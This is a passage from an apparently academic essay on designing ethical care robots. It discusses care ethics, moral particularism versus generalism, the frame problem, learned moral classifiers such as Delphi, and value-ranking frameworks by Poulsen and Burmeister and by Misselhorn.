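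Tamir's objection works against treating the robot itself as a carer. It has less force against van Wynsberghe, who uses care ethics to judge the whole arrangement of nurse, resident and machine. Her approach requires the nurse wearing HAL to be able to respond to the resident, but it doesn't require HAL to have motives. Tamir's alternative is another list of values for designers to adopt before the robot is in use, so rejecting care ethics doesn't avoid setting principles in advance.

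Chan, by contrast, wants care ethics to be the central framework for designing care robots. He finds existing robot guidelines too general and thinks Tronto's elements are concrete enough to build from. For example, he derives from attentiveness the requirements that a robot announce itself in private spaces and switch off its video during intimate procedures. Despite his remark about universal values, he wants designers to install a basic ethical framework that guides the robot at first and can be adjusted by the robot as it learns. He thinks it impractical to expect a robot to develop suitable values merely by observing people. His claim that fixing values is unwise or impossible therefore applies to purely top-down design and is compatible with fixing some values in advance.

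Care ethics may be less concrete than Chan believes. Any designer who valued privacy would switch off the camera in the bathroom, even without knowing Tronto's work. Deception is a harder test. Families of people with Alzheimer's disease can use a device called Simulated Presence, which plays a recording of a relative's side of a telephone call about shared memories. The patient may mistake each playing for a new conversation. Chan would permit this kind of deception if the designer means well by the patient, the patient actually benefits, no workable alternative exists, and the deception infringes her autonomy no more than other means would. Tamir states that deception is unethical under care ethics, but then permits a minimum of it under the ethics of techno-care. Chan and Tamir agree almost exactly about what a robot may do but disagree about what care ethics implies, which would be odd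 if its implications were clear.

Pirni and colleagues combine care ethics with two principles, autonomy and vulnerability. They call these principles "orientative", borrowing Kant's idea of a point that people can steer by without ever reaching. Autonomy, as they define it, includes taking account of the autonomy of others, so it doesn't mean doing whatever one likes. They consider everyone vulnerable, not only the sick, because everyone depends on other people. The robot starts with both principles, so it doesn't have to learn how to behave from nothing, and then corrects itself according to whether people approve of what it does. The researchers call this a revised bottom-up approach, although the robot has both principles before it meets anyone.

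They also insist that neither principle takes priority, even in extreme conflicts. This works as long as a compromise is available. If Louis falls and doesn't want his daughters-in-law to know, the robot can offer to ring a neighbour. But if he refuses every call, the principles conflict, and the robot must either ring somebody or leave him on the floor. It would then have to decide using what it has learned from people's reactions. Louis will scold it for ringing and his daughters-in-law for not ringing, so someone must already have decided whose disapproval counts for more.

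## Whether moral principles can be written down without exceptions

A designer could try to settle the case of Louis, who doesn't want his family to hear about his falls, with a rule that the robot always rings somebody after a fall. She would soon want an exception for falls he can get up from, and then an exception to that exception for falls in which he hits his head. Moral generalists believe that principles lie behind judgements like these, even if they would take a long time to state in full, while moral particularists deny it. If the particularists are right, there is no complete code of ethics for a care robot, so nobody can write one, however well she knows the robot's users.

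Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, who are generalists, point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) that principles can serve as standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, and as guides, which help people choose well. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is hopeless as advice. "Have a diversified portfolio" is more useful as a guide. A care robot needs a guide, so an argument that morality has no exceptionless standards doesn't by itself show that a robot can't have good rules to follow.

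### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, relies on the holism of reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defines this as the doctrine that a fact which supports an act or belief in one case may be irrelevant in another, or may even count against it. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons for action can change in the same way, since illegality usually counts against an act but may count in its favour for somebody protesting against the law. Dancy sees no reason to think that moral reasons behave differently.

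Suppose a woman with dementia asks her robot when her husband, who died nine years ago, will be home. If the robot tells her he is dead, she will grieve as if she had just heard the news, forget it by supper and ask again. Most people would hesitate to make the robot tell her. On Ross's view of duty, the truth is still a reason to tell her, but her distress outweighs it. A holist can say instead that the truth is no longer a reason at all, because people need the truth to understand and manage their lives, and she can't remember this truth long enough to use it.

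It is hard to tell which description is correct, because the right act is the same under both. In *Moral Particularism*, Hooker (1999) suggests a possible test when he observes that an outweighed reason for action leaves a trace. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to deal with an emergency still owes an apology. If a carer who changes the subject has something to regret, the truth was outweighed; otherwise, it gave her no reason to speak. Carers may well disagree about whether she has anything to regret.

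The example also falls short of a full reversal. The answer would hurt the woman because of what it is about, and she would be just as upset if it were false. In a full reversal, the truth of the answer must itself make giving it worse. For example, if a burglar at the door asks the robot whether she is alone in the house, a true answer would help him because it is true.

### Why McDowell thinks virtue cannot be codified

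McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, draws on Aristotle to reach a similar position. On his account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and he compares this sensitivity to perception. She can't have it for kindness alone, because she must also notice when fairness matters more, as when one person's right outweighs the fact that another will be upset. For example, a carer who always stayed with whichever resident was saddest to see her go would neglect the others.

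McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When courage calls for facing a danger, she doesn't see the danger as even an outweighed reason to run away, because the situation has silenced that reason. On the Rossian account, the privacy of the man who has had a stroke in the bathroom still counts against opening the door, but McDowell's virtuous carer may not see it as a reason to stay outside at all.

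McDowell then argues that nobody can codify this sensitivity. If someone reduced a person's view of how to live to a set of rules, however subtle, cases would inevitably turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind, because the rules never fully captured what she thought. McDowell also rejects ranking concerns in advance, even with a different ranking for each type of situation. He gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She acts well because she sees the friend's trouble as the important fact, and no general ranking guarantees that she will notice the right fact. This argument directly challenges a designer who wants to rank health above privacy before the robot is in use.

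McDowell thinks people resist this conclusion because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a rule that somebody could state. He attacks this assumption with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. Nothing he did before 1000 ruled this out. Other people go on to 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, and McDowell denies that a rule in their heads explains this agreement any better. Moral learning relies on the same shared sense. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some discussion of why, and can then handle new ones.

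McDowell's argument about rules removes one reason for assuming that a moral code must exist, but it does not show that none does. The argument also applies to arithmetic, yet people can state the rule for adding 2 and machines follow it without trouble. Ridge and McKeever remark that if Kant's supreme moral principle had the same status as a basic rule of logic, Kantians would have no reason to worry. To show that there is no moral code, McDowell needs his further claim that awkward cases will always turn up. His support for this claim is Aristotle's remark that moral generalizations hold only for the most part, and an appeal to how things look "to an unprejudiced eye".

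His view also doesn't favour robots that learn from cases over robots with principles. He says pupils can learn from so few examples because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. A robot shares neither, so it might continue a series of moral examples as strangely as the man who writes 1004.

### From variable reasons to no principles

The argument from holism to particularism, in its boldest form, has three steps:

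1. Any feature that is a reason in one case could be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another.
2. A moral principle picks out a feature that counts the same way in every case.
3. So there are no true moral principles.

Ridge and McKeever reject the second step, because a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. They read Kant as holding that a person's happiness is a reason to promote it if doing so is consistent with the moral law, and no reason otherwise. Happiness then counts in some cases and not others, as holism requires, but a principle determines which. A designer could likewise write that the truth of an answer is a reason to give it unless the listener would use it to harm someone, or would be distressed by it and unable to retain it.

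Hooker shows how short such conditions can be. He holds that keeping a promise always counts in favour of an act if the promise is morally permissible and was made without coercion or deception. Dancy tries to refute simpler principles about promises by asking what follows if he has promised not to keep his next three promises. Hooker's version can deal with this because he treats a promise to break a promise to someone else as immoral, and so as having no force. He also holds that pleasure counts in favour of an act only if it is not sadistic. If a resident laughs whenever the robot startles his roommate, his pleasure is then no reason for the robot to do it again, as it would be if all pleasure counted.

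Dancy replies that this process of adding conditions has no obvious stopping point and that, even if it does stop, the result no longer describes only the reason. The fact that nobody forced me to make a promise is not a reason to keep it, but only enables the promise to be a reason. The generalist therefore ends up with a guarantee that there is a reason somewhere in the description, and Dancy asks why a reason should need a guarantee. This is a fair point about explanation, but it matters less to a designer, because her robot has to check that the listener can retain the answer regardless of whether that fact is a reason or only a condition for one.

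Dancy also argues that if holism is true, any principle that fit every case would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are. If goodness simply is pleasure without malice, to take Ridge and McKeever's example, the principle that follows is no accident, even though it makes the value of pleasure depend on context. An accidental regularity would be good enough for a designer if it held wherever her robots worked, but she would have less reason to trust it in a new setting, because nothing would explain why it had held so far.

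Selim Berker, whose objection Ridge and McKeever report, attacks the view from another side. Suppose that *r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ are all the reasons in a situation, each with its direction, and that a function *f* turns them into a verdict:

verdict = *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ)

In the example of the fourth glass of wine, the weighted sum of wishes and health is one such function. According to Berker, particularists must deny that anyone could state *f* in finite terms, because otherwise they are committed to many exceptionless principles. But if they deny it, it is unclear what it means to say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act, since the reason has no stable connection with what one should do. Other philosophers have disputed the argument, but it shows that particularists need to explain how reasons combine, as well as give examples of reasons that vary.

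Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a more moderate, weak particularism, on which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Dancy himself allows that a few reasons may be invariant. The strongest version of particularism he considers defensible is only the claim that moral thought doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of principles. A designer can accept all of this and still build in the invariant reasons. Hooker suggests, for example, that causing the involuntary death of a person who threatens nobody always counts against an act.

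### Principles with hedges

A moral principle may not need to include every exception. Väyrynen (2009), in *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, argues that a principle can have exceptions and still explain why acts are right or wrong. A hedged principle comes with an account of what would make an exception permissible, so a person can understand it without knowing a list of them. Somebody who knows why honesty matters can recognise that it matters differently when a woman can't remember the answer to her question, even if nobody has mentioned dementia to him.

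Ridge and McKeever describe a related idea from Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who say that lying is wrong under normal or privileged conditions. Those conditions can fail because something more important is at stake, or because the reason for the rule is absent, as in a game where deception is part of the fun. For example, a companion robot that bluffs at cards does not wrong the resident it is playing against.

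Adding a hedge such as "under normal conditions" makes a principle more plausible but harder to program. "Tell the truth under normal conditions" is good guidance for a carer, who can usually tell a card game from a conversation about her employer's medicines. Software needs a way to make the same distinction. The designer can list the abnormal conditions, which brings back the problem of the endless list, or train the robot to recognise them. The designer could also have the robot fetch a person when it is unsure, but this works only if the robot can recognise when it should be unsure.

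### Learning from cases without a written principle

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), defend generalism by looking at how factual information changes moral judgements. We learn that an act broke a promise and think it wrong. We then learn that breaking the promise saved a life and think it right, until we hear that many more people died as a result. People learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples like these, then apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible if the acts we call right had nothing in common that could be described in factual terms. They conclude that there must be a pattern, and that a statement of it would be a principle.

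Particularists who accept the "shapelessness" of moral terms deny that any such factual pattern exists. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu finds none of the arguments against shapelessness compelling, so he regards particularism as still tenable. McDowell would add that appealing to patterns makes learning no less remarkable, because the pupil would have to guess a universal formula from a handful of examples, which is at least as hard as applying the term correctly to new cases without one.

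Neural networks are relevant to this dispute because they learn from examples without being given a formula. Dancy had suggested that they might help explain how moral learning can happen without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained a small network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die, with details such as the motive or the consequences. The network learned to classify these cases as acceptable or unacceptable and could then classify new ones. Guarini concluded that some classification is possible without consulting explicit principles. But he thought that principles best explain reclassification, in which someone who realises that she has judged two similar cases differently has to work out which difference between them matters and perhaps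 change one of her verdicts.

Later systems learned from far more material. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) describes Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on about 1.7 million examples to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. Delphi could respond to the kind of changes in context that particularists emphasise. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save your child was acceptable, and that killing one to please your child was wrong. It generalised better than language models without this training, but it had limited cultural awareness and reproduced common biases. The team found promise in combining Delphi's learned judgements with explicit constraints.

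Guarini's network and Delphi offer some support to both sides. Neither had a written list of principles to consult, which supports Dancy's claim that competent judgement doesn't require one. But each network, once trained, is a fixed mathematical function from descriptions to verdicts, so its success suggests that the judgements it learned do have a pattern, though it may be far too complicated for anyone to state as a principle. Neither system shows which verdicts are correct, because both learned from people's judgements. Misselhorn also objects on practical grounds to relying on such learning alone, because nobody can point to the part of the system that contains its moral capacity, its behaviour is hard to predict and explain, and users would be at risk. In 2019 she wanted to confine purely bottom-up systems to strictly controlled laboratory conditions.

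### Whether strangers can rely on a particularist

Hooker's main practical objection to particularism concerns trust. Imagine that Patty, a committed particularist, asks a farmer to help her bring in her crop this week and promises to help with his next month. If she breaks her promise, he will go bankrupt. He can't enforce it or rely on her reputation, and he knows nothing about her except her moral outlook. Patty thinks that any fact might cancel the moral force of a promise, so the farmer can't predict what she will do. Gerry, who accepts Ross-style principles, makes the same offer. He thinks that a promise always counts unless it was immoral or somebody obtained it by force or fraud. He would break his word to save the life or limb of someone close to him, but few other facts could make him do so. Hooker concludes that the farmer should deal with Gerry.

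Hooker does not assume that Patty would act wrongly more often than Gerry. Someone who never broke a promise would be more predictable than Gerry but would sometimes behave badly. He claims that if the two theories are otherwise equally plausible, the one that lets strangers trust each other is better. Dancy replies, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles*, that we can rely on people by and large to do what is right in the circumstances, just as we rely on them to act sensibly without first giving them principles of rationality.

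A family buying a care robot is in a similar position to the farmer in Hooker's example, because they haven't seen how the robot behaves. They can't rely on its good sense as Dancy relies on people's. But the manufacturer can test the robot on thousands of cases before selling it, and Hooker excludes this kind of evidence from his example. He admits that he trusts his particularist friends because he has seen how they behave. Testing helps the family only if the robot's behaviour in the tested cases reliably predicts its behaviour in other cases. If any new detail might reverse its judgement, as holism allows, a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems.

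Principles can also protect against special pleading, in which people make exceptions that suit them. Ridge and McKeever note that someone who adopts a principle before her interests are at stake may find special pleading easier to resist. Dancy's remedy is to look at the case again, as hard as one can. A robot has no interests of its own, but the people who instruct it do. A tired son who tells it that his mother's refusal doesn't count tonight may sincerely believe that tonight is an exception.

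Particularists worry about the opposite fault, inflexibly forcing a complicated situation into a familiar category. Ridge and McKeever cite research from other fields comparing rules with expert judgement, much of which suggests that the rules do better. This gives only limited support for giving a robot rules. Researchers can check a medical prediction against what happens to the patient, but no comparable outcome shows whether the robot was right to ring Louis's family.

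### The frame problem

Critics of machine ethics often support the claim of impossibility with the frame problem, a puzzle in artificial intelligence that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose a robot represents its world in classical logic and carries a glass from the kitchen to the bedside. The robot can infer from a statement of what the act changes that the glass is now by the bed. It can't infer that the curtains are still closed or that the tablets are still in their box, because the statement doesn't rule out that moving the glass changed them. The designer could add a separate statement for each fact that an act leaves unchanged, but a robot with 100 acts and 1,000 facts might need nearly 100,000 of them. Logicians have since largely solved this technical problem, for instance by letting the robot assume that a fact stays the same unless it has information otherwise.

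A wider problem is how to tell which facts are relevant. As Misselhorn describes it, any new piece of information might affect everything else an agent believes. Suppose a resident refuses her evening tablet. The date is normally irrelevant, but it matters if her husband died on this day last year and she has hardly spoken since breakfast. The tablet's colour is normally irrelevant too, unless the pharmacy has changed brands and she thinks it is the wrong medicine. The robot can't check every fact it has for a possible connection, and a rule for which facts to ignore would need its own exceptions.

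The wider frame problem suggests that human thinking doesn't consist entirely of following programmable rules. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue that this favours the view that exceptionless general principles can't fully systematise morality. It also suggests that people don't need such principles to master morality. Misselhorn points out that Horgan and Timmons accept that principles can partly systematise morality, so she thinks the frame problem isn't a conclusive argument against top-down machines.

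The argument is stronger against principles as guides to decisions than as standards of rightness. It shows at most that people can't, or needn't, work out what to do by applying a complete set of rules. Such a set could still be true, and could explain why their judgements were right, even if nobody could use it. The difficulty of finding the relevant facts also arises without principles. McDowell's virtuous person has to see which fact is salient, and a robot without principles has no list of things to look for. With a principle, it would at least look for signs of distress before repeating a question. Language models have become good at picking out relevant details from ordinary descriptions, although nobody has stated rules for doing so. This reduces the practical problem, but it supports Horgan and Timmons's view that competence doesn't require a complete set of principles.

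### Disagreement about which principles are true

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that a main motive for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history, and none of their proposals has won wide agreement. But this disagreement doesn't show that morality can't be codified, because there might be one correct code that people disagree about. People might also agree about every case they met and still be unable to state a code that covered them all.

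Misselhorn distinguishes the frame problem from what the political philosopher John Rawls called reasonable pluralism. Neither the public nor philosophers agree on moral principles, and people's intuitions about cases don't clearly favour Kantian ethics, utilitarianism or any other theory. A reasonable, well-informed person can therefore reject a principle that a designer considers obvious.

What a designer should do depends on whether the problem is disagreement or uncodifiability. If people disagree about the principles, the designer can ask whose view should govern the robot, and for many matters the natural answer is the person it looks after. Deferring to that person would not solve uncodifiability. A resident who ranks independence above safety has given the robot another general principle, and in some cases following it may seem wrong even to her. She would then need a way to correct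 the robot on the spot. Conversely, a machine with perfect judgement about cases would not end reasonable disagreement, because people would still dispute whether its judgement was perfect.

### A robot with ten perceptions

A care robot has a much narrower job than McDowell's virtuous person. The Andersons' eldercare robot, for example, had ten yes-or-no perceptions, so it could distinguish at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) situations. Somebody could write a table of what it does in each one, with no exceptions. This would also be possible if a trained network replaced the learned principle, as long as the network no longer changed and always gave the same output for the same input. The table would be a complete guide for a machine, but philosophers on both sides would refuse to call it a moral principle, because it lists verdicts without explaining them.

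Particularism can therefore show only that the table may be wrong, not that designers are unable to codify what a robot of this kind does. The table may be wrong because two situations that look the same to the robot may call for different acts. One woman refuses her tablet because it makes her dizzy, and another because her nephew is waiting at the door to take her out. If the robot perceives only "refused medication", it must treat them alike. The designer can add a perception to separate them, but each new one doubles the number of possible situations, and 30 would produce more than a billion. The designer would then need a principle or a trained network to fill in the table, and some reason to trust it on lines that nobody had read.

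A narrow range of tasks also weakens the argument. Holism is the claim that any reason could count differently in some case, but a reason could still count the same way in every case that a reminder robot meets. Dancy's examples include a torturer whose brow needs wiping and a promise to break promises, which are rare in nursing homes. Misleading a bereaved woman with dementia is a more common problem, so a designer can foresee it and write a condition for it.

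Rare exceptions add up when many robots are in use. If 10,000 robots each made 20 prompts a day, they would make 73 million in a year, and an exception that arose once in a million prompts would arise 73 times. Limiting what the robot can do limits the harm in those cases, since a machine that can only speak and ring for help can't force anyone to swallow a tablet. The robot can still meet situations its designer didn't plan for. She can program it to fetch a person when that happens, but it then has to recognise such a situation even when the person's refusal sounds like any other.

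## Fixing some values and letting the care recipient rank the rest

A designer who can't foresee every situation can leave some decisions to the person the robot looks after. Poulsen and Burmeister, who study information systems in Australia, would build some values permanently into a care robot and let each patient rank the others. Misselhorn, a philosopher in Göttingen, would fix the list of values and let each user decide how much each one counts. Both designs are hybrids. In 2019, Poulsen and Burmeister called theirs purely theoretical, and Misselhorn offered hers as a roadmap that nobody had yet followed.

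### The Attentive framework

Poulsen and Burmeister believe that the carer and the patient decide together what good care is, so they don't want designers to make every trade-off in advance. Their Attentive framework separates intrinsic values, which describe the goal of care, from extrinsic values, which describe how a particular patient wants the robot to treat her as it pursues that goal. Designers hard-code the intrinsic values, and the patient ranks the extrinsic ones. When a robot bathes a patient, for example, hygiene is an intrinsic value because the bath is meant to get her clean. Quietness is extrinsic because one patient may want silence and another may want the radio on.

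Philosophers usually call something intrinsically valuable if it matters for its own sake, and extrinsically valuable if it is a means to something else. Poulsen and Burmeister adopt these definitions, but their examples don't fit them well. Silence isn't a means to getting clean, and many people value independence for its own sake, yet the framework counts both as extrinsic. In practice, Poulsen and Burmeister call a value intrinsic if the patient can't change it and extrinsic if she usually can. Designers would still settle some trade-offs involving extrinsic values, such as how fast a robotic arm moves.

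In the 2019 collection by Poulsen and colleagues, Poulsen calls the result "limited moral freedom", meaning that the robot may make moral decisions only in situations its designers have specified. He would give a surgical robot no such freedom, because a patient could be hurt if the robot changed course during an operation to respect one of her values.

The robot keeps a priority list for each patient, with five categories running from "most valued" to "least valued", and it considers the highest values first when it chooses an act. To keep the list accurate, it goes through four stages that Poulsen and Burmeister call the affirmation of values:

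1. It asks the patient or her guardian what she values.
2. It listens for anything they tell it about her values without being asked.
3. It confers with her other carers.
4. It checks its own interpretation of what it has learned.

Poulsen and Burmeister think the robot needs "computational consciousness" to do this. By this they mean functions such as observing a situation and deliberating about it, not inner experience. They propose using LIDA, a program that partly implements a psychological theory of consciousness. A much simpler program could look up a list, but interpreting what patients do is harder. For instance, the robot would have to tell whether a woman who leaves her door open wants company or fresh air.

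### Knock or enter

Poulsen and Burmeister illustrate the list with a robot that delivers medicine in a nursing home. A patient has woken late and is getting out of bed. The robot outside her door assumes she is awake but doesn't know that she is only partly dressed. Its goal is her wellbeing, an intrinsic value, and it has to decide how to pursue that goal.

The robot knocks if she ranks privacy first. It also knocks if she ranks independence first, after considering whether to call a human carer and deciding against it. In the third case, she enjoys unexpected visits and is happy for staff and other patients to let themselves in. She ranks social connectedness first, followed by independence and autonomy, then respect, then consent and privacy, and finally dignity. The robot goes in and reminds her to take her medicine.

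Poulsen and Burmeister add that if dignity or privacy had been "highly valued", the robot would most likely have knocked, or asked another patient or a carer to go in. That seems sensible, but a robot that always put her top value first would go in whether privacy came second or last, because going in serves her wish for company better than knocking does. To give the second value weight, the robot needs a measure of how much more she values company than privacy. The five categories don't provide one, so the designer has to supply it.

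Suppose that going in scores +1 for social connectedness and −1 each for privacy and dignity, while knocking scores zero. If the categories are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, going in scores 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 on the woman's list, and the robot enters. If she moved dignity up to "highly valued", going in would score 5 − 2 − 4 = −1, and the robot would knock. Suppose another designer makes each category worth twice the one below it, so that they are worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Going in then scores 16 − 2 − 8 = 6 on the changed list, and the robot enters. Given the same priorities, one manufacturer's robot would knock and the other's would enter her bedroom. The framework is meant to keep designers from making such trade-offs, but in this example the designer makes one by choosing the points.

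McDowell's objection to ranking concerns in advance also applies when the patient does the ranking. A patient can value company above everything else and still not want it while she is dressing. She could add that exception if she thought of it, or the designer could have the robot knock whenever it can't tell whether a person is dressed.

### What experts and survey respondents thought

Poulsen and Burmeister tested the framework in 2017 by asking people to judge written scenarios. Nobody used or watched a working robot.

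They began with four experts: a registered nurse, a robotics academic, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three agreed that the framework was sensitive to values and would deliver good, customised care, but the four disagreed about whether it was acceptable. All four objected to a robot offering comfort.

The experts also objected to the robot's attempts at persuasion, which included bringing the medicine to the patient's mouth. The nurse said that professional standards ruled out threats, intimidation, misdirection and lying. The robotics academic warned that a patient might already have taken the tablet without the robot noticing, and could be pushed into taking a second dose. The computer ethicist suggested that the robot stand in front of the television instead, but Poulsen and Burmeister thought the nurse might consider that intimidation too. Poulsen and Burmeister removed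 direct persuasion from the scenarios before the next phase, so professionals had in effect ruled it out for every patient, including any who would have liked a robot that insisted.

The second phase was an online survey. Of the 102 respondents from around the world, 50 completed it, and the figures below come from those 50. Respondents imagined themselves as the patient in two scenarios, and in each one the researchers changed the top-ranked value twice.

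| Scenario | Value ranked first | Said the robot respected how they want to be treated | Would trust its decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First scenario | Autonomy | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| First scenario | Respect | 40 | 30 |
| First scenario | Dignity | 20 | 35 |
| Knock or enter | Privacy | 45 | 48 |
| Knock or enter | Independence | 41 | 39 |
| Knock or enter | Social connectedness | 38 | 37 |

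On average, 38 of the 50 respondents approved of the robot's conduct. Approval was lower in the first scenario, which concerned dignity. Only 20 said the robot had respected how they wanted to be treated, and 25 said it had not. The article does not describe this scenario, so we can't tell whether respondents disliked what the robot did or thought it had misunderstood dignity. At least 15 people said they would trust the robot's decision in this scenario without saying that it respected their wishes, so trust in this survey can't be taken as approval.

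The survey is a weak test of customisation. In the knock-or-enter scenario, the robot knocks under two of the three rankings, so only one ranking leads it to act differently. The researchers also assigned the rankings, so a respondent who would hate a robot walking in had to imagine being someone who wouldn't mind. The answers suggest that most respondents thought the robot's action followed reasonably from the ranking, but they don't show that a robot could work out a real patient's ranking.

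Of the respondents, 66% said they were likely or very likely to use such a robot, and 82% wanted to be able to change how it makes decisions. Only 20% would trust it inherently, while 66% would first need to understand how it decides. The design meets these wishes only in part. Patients can influence their own lists, but Poulsen and Burmeister concede that patients probably couldn't examine or change how a conscious robot reasons from the list to an act. A woman who finds the robot in her bedroom could move privacy up her list without ever learning whether the robot came in because it followed the list or because it misread it.

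Only 12 of the people who completed the survey were aged between 50 and 79, so the sample included few people who resembled nursing-home residents. Poulsen and colleagues nevertheless say in their 2018 review that the study proved the framework valid. Poulsen and Burmeister are more careful in their own article, where they call for trials of the design process and a study of older people and their carers.

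### Which values the designer fixes

In the 2018 review, Poulsen, Burmeister and David Tien developed the framework into an approach they call Values in Motion Design, which includes a procedure for sorting values. As in van Wynsberghe's method, experts compare a care practice with and without the robot. They then consult regulations, nursing codes and healthcare standards to find the intrinsic values, and class all others as extrinsic. Older people and carers then join a workshop, where they can add extrinsic values but not intrinsic ones, so the experts alone decide which values patients cannot rank.

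Bathing is again the example. A designer might program the robot to draw a curtain round the bath to protect the patient's dignity. But the patient might dislike enclosed spaces, feel threatened when shut in with a machine, or want to talk to a partner in the doorway. Values in Motion Design therefore gives the robot several behaviours, some of which conflict, and has it choose among them by observing what the patient prefers.

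The division between fixed and ranked values has changed from one publication to the next. In *Tackling Loneliness in Diverse Communities*, a set of conference slides, Burmeister (2022) names safety and dignity as the values designers should build in, although both earlier works had left dignity open to ranking.

| Value | Bathing example, 2018 | Attentive framework, 2019 | Slides, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
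| Safety | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Dignity | Ranked | Ranked when delivering medicine | Fixed |
| Privacy | Ranked | Fixed in bathing, ranked when delivering medicine | Not classified |
| Comfort | Ranked | Fixed | Not classified |
| Emergency help | Ranked | Fixed | Not classified |

Some of this variation is intended, because Poulsen and Burmeister hold that each care practice has its own intrinsic values. A designer might reasonably guarantee more privacy in the bath than at the bedroom door. But that doesn't explain why patients can rank privacy in one account of bathing when it is fixed in the other. The procedure could produce either result. Nursing codes commonly require respect for dignity and privacy as well as safety, so experts who applied them strictly might leave patients very little to rank.

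It may be better to fix part of each value and leave the rest to the care recipient than to sort whole values into those that are fixed and those the recipient can rank. For privacy, a designer could guarantee that nobody outside the care team ever sees images of a patient, and let the patient decide whether the robot knocks. Most participants in Draper and Sorell's focus groups treated safety this way, letting Louis choose whom the robot called after a fall, but not whether it called anyone.

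Fixing some values also leaves the patient less to decide. In the 2018 example, the bathing robot has cameras to find dirt and to check that the patient's head is above water. For privacy, it averts its humanlike eyes and deletes the recordings a few hours later, once nobody is likely to need them as evidence of an injury. A patient who ranks privacy first might find the averted eyes reassuring, but the cameras still record her. She can't choose a bath without them, because they serve hygiene and safety, which the designer has fixed. Fixing privacy too would have given the designer a stronger reason to look for sensors that take no pictures.

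People can agree to fix a value and still mean different things by it. Burmeister's slides report interviews about robots that might relieve loneliness among older LGBT+ people. An outreach provider said that safety for this group includes not being outed. An engineer thought safety for a social robot might mean keeping what people tell it confidential. If a robot mentions a woman's late wife in front of a visitor who didn't know she had been married to a woman, it may have made her unsafe in both senses, although nobody is physically hurt.

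This research also gives some support to letting individuals adjust a robot. *Value sensitive design of social robots* (2025) drew on 33 interviews with LGBT+ older adults, service providers, healthcare professionals and robot experts, and identified 16 relevant values. The earlier *Value sensing robots* (2020) found that a key value for this community was receiving no special attention in care. Burmeister, however, suggests that a conversational robot might encourage LGBT+ elders to explore their gender identity. Some people might welcome that, but others would see it as special attention they don't want.

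### When fixed values conflict

Under the 2018 review, the robot may not rank one intrinsic value above another, or an extrinsic value above an intrinsic one. Poulsen and Burmeister's examples of intrinsic values include both safety and freedom. Suppose a resident who is unsteady on her feet wants to walk in the garden alone after rain. The robot can let her go and risk her safety, or block the door and take away her freedom. Her priority list includes neither value, so the framework doesn't determine what the robot should do.

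A designer could try to avoid the problem by treating intrinsic values as minimum conditions. Let *s*ᵢ(*a*) be how well an act *a* serves intrinsic value *i*, and let *m*ᵢ be the least that the designer will accept. The robot may then perform *a* only if

*s*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *m*ᵢ for every intrinsic value *i*

and it uses the patient's list to choose among the acts that pass. Walking beside the resident might pass on both safety and freedom. If she refuses company, perhaps no act will pass. The designer can prevent such dead ends by lowering one of the minimums, but she has then decided, before meeting the resident, whether safety or freedom gives way. The robot could instead fetch a nurse, if there is one.

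The rule against placing extrinsic values above intrinsic ones creates a problem when a patient refuses treatment. In the study's scenarios, every ranking led the robot towards the same intrinsic goal, so patients could influence how it delivered the medicine but not whether they should take it. A competent patient who permanently refuses a tablet is rejecting that goal. Even if she puts autonomy at the top of her list, everything on the list ranks below wellbeing. MedEthEx, whose principle was fixed entirely in advance, would give her more say, because it let a fully autonomous refusal outweigh even the prevention of death. Poulsen and Burmeister could appeal to freedom, which they count as intrinsic, but that would produce another conflict between fixed values.

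### Misselhorn's value profiles

Misselhorn lets the user weigh health and safety along with everything else. Her fixed list comes from the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten. Misselhorn says people are morally entitled to the capabilities they need to live well, which include life, bodily health and integrity, the use of their minds and senses, and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. She credits the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh with first applying the approach to care robots, in 2012.

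A list of capabilities suits a robot that has to respect people's choices, because the robot can protect an opportunity without making anyone take it. It can offer lunch, keep the food within reach and accept that the person isn't hungry. The list also limits which wishes the robot serves. Misselhorn argues that a care system should ignore a user's preference for offending or injuring other people, even if acting on it would improve his wellbeing.

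People give capabilities different weights, and the weights change over a lifetime. Misselhorn thinks that people who have not yet reached old age find it hard to anticipate how they will see things then, so designers should ask those who have. Her design has four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who need care about what matters to them, and use the capabilities to sort the answers.
2. They write scenarios in which these values conflict in everyday care, such as whether the robot should constantly report a user's medical condition to a hospital.
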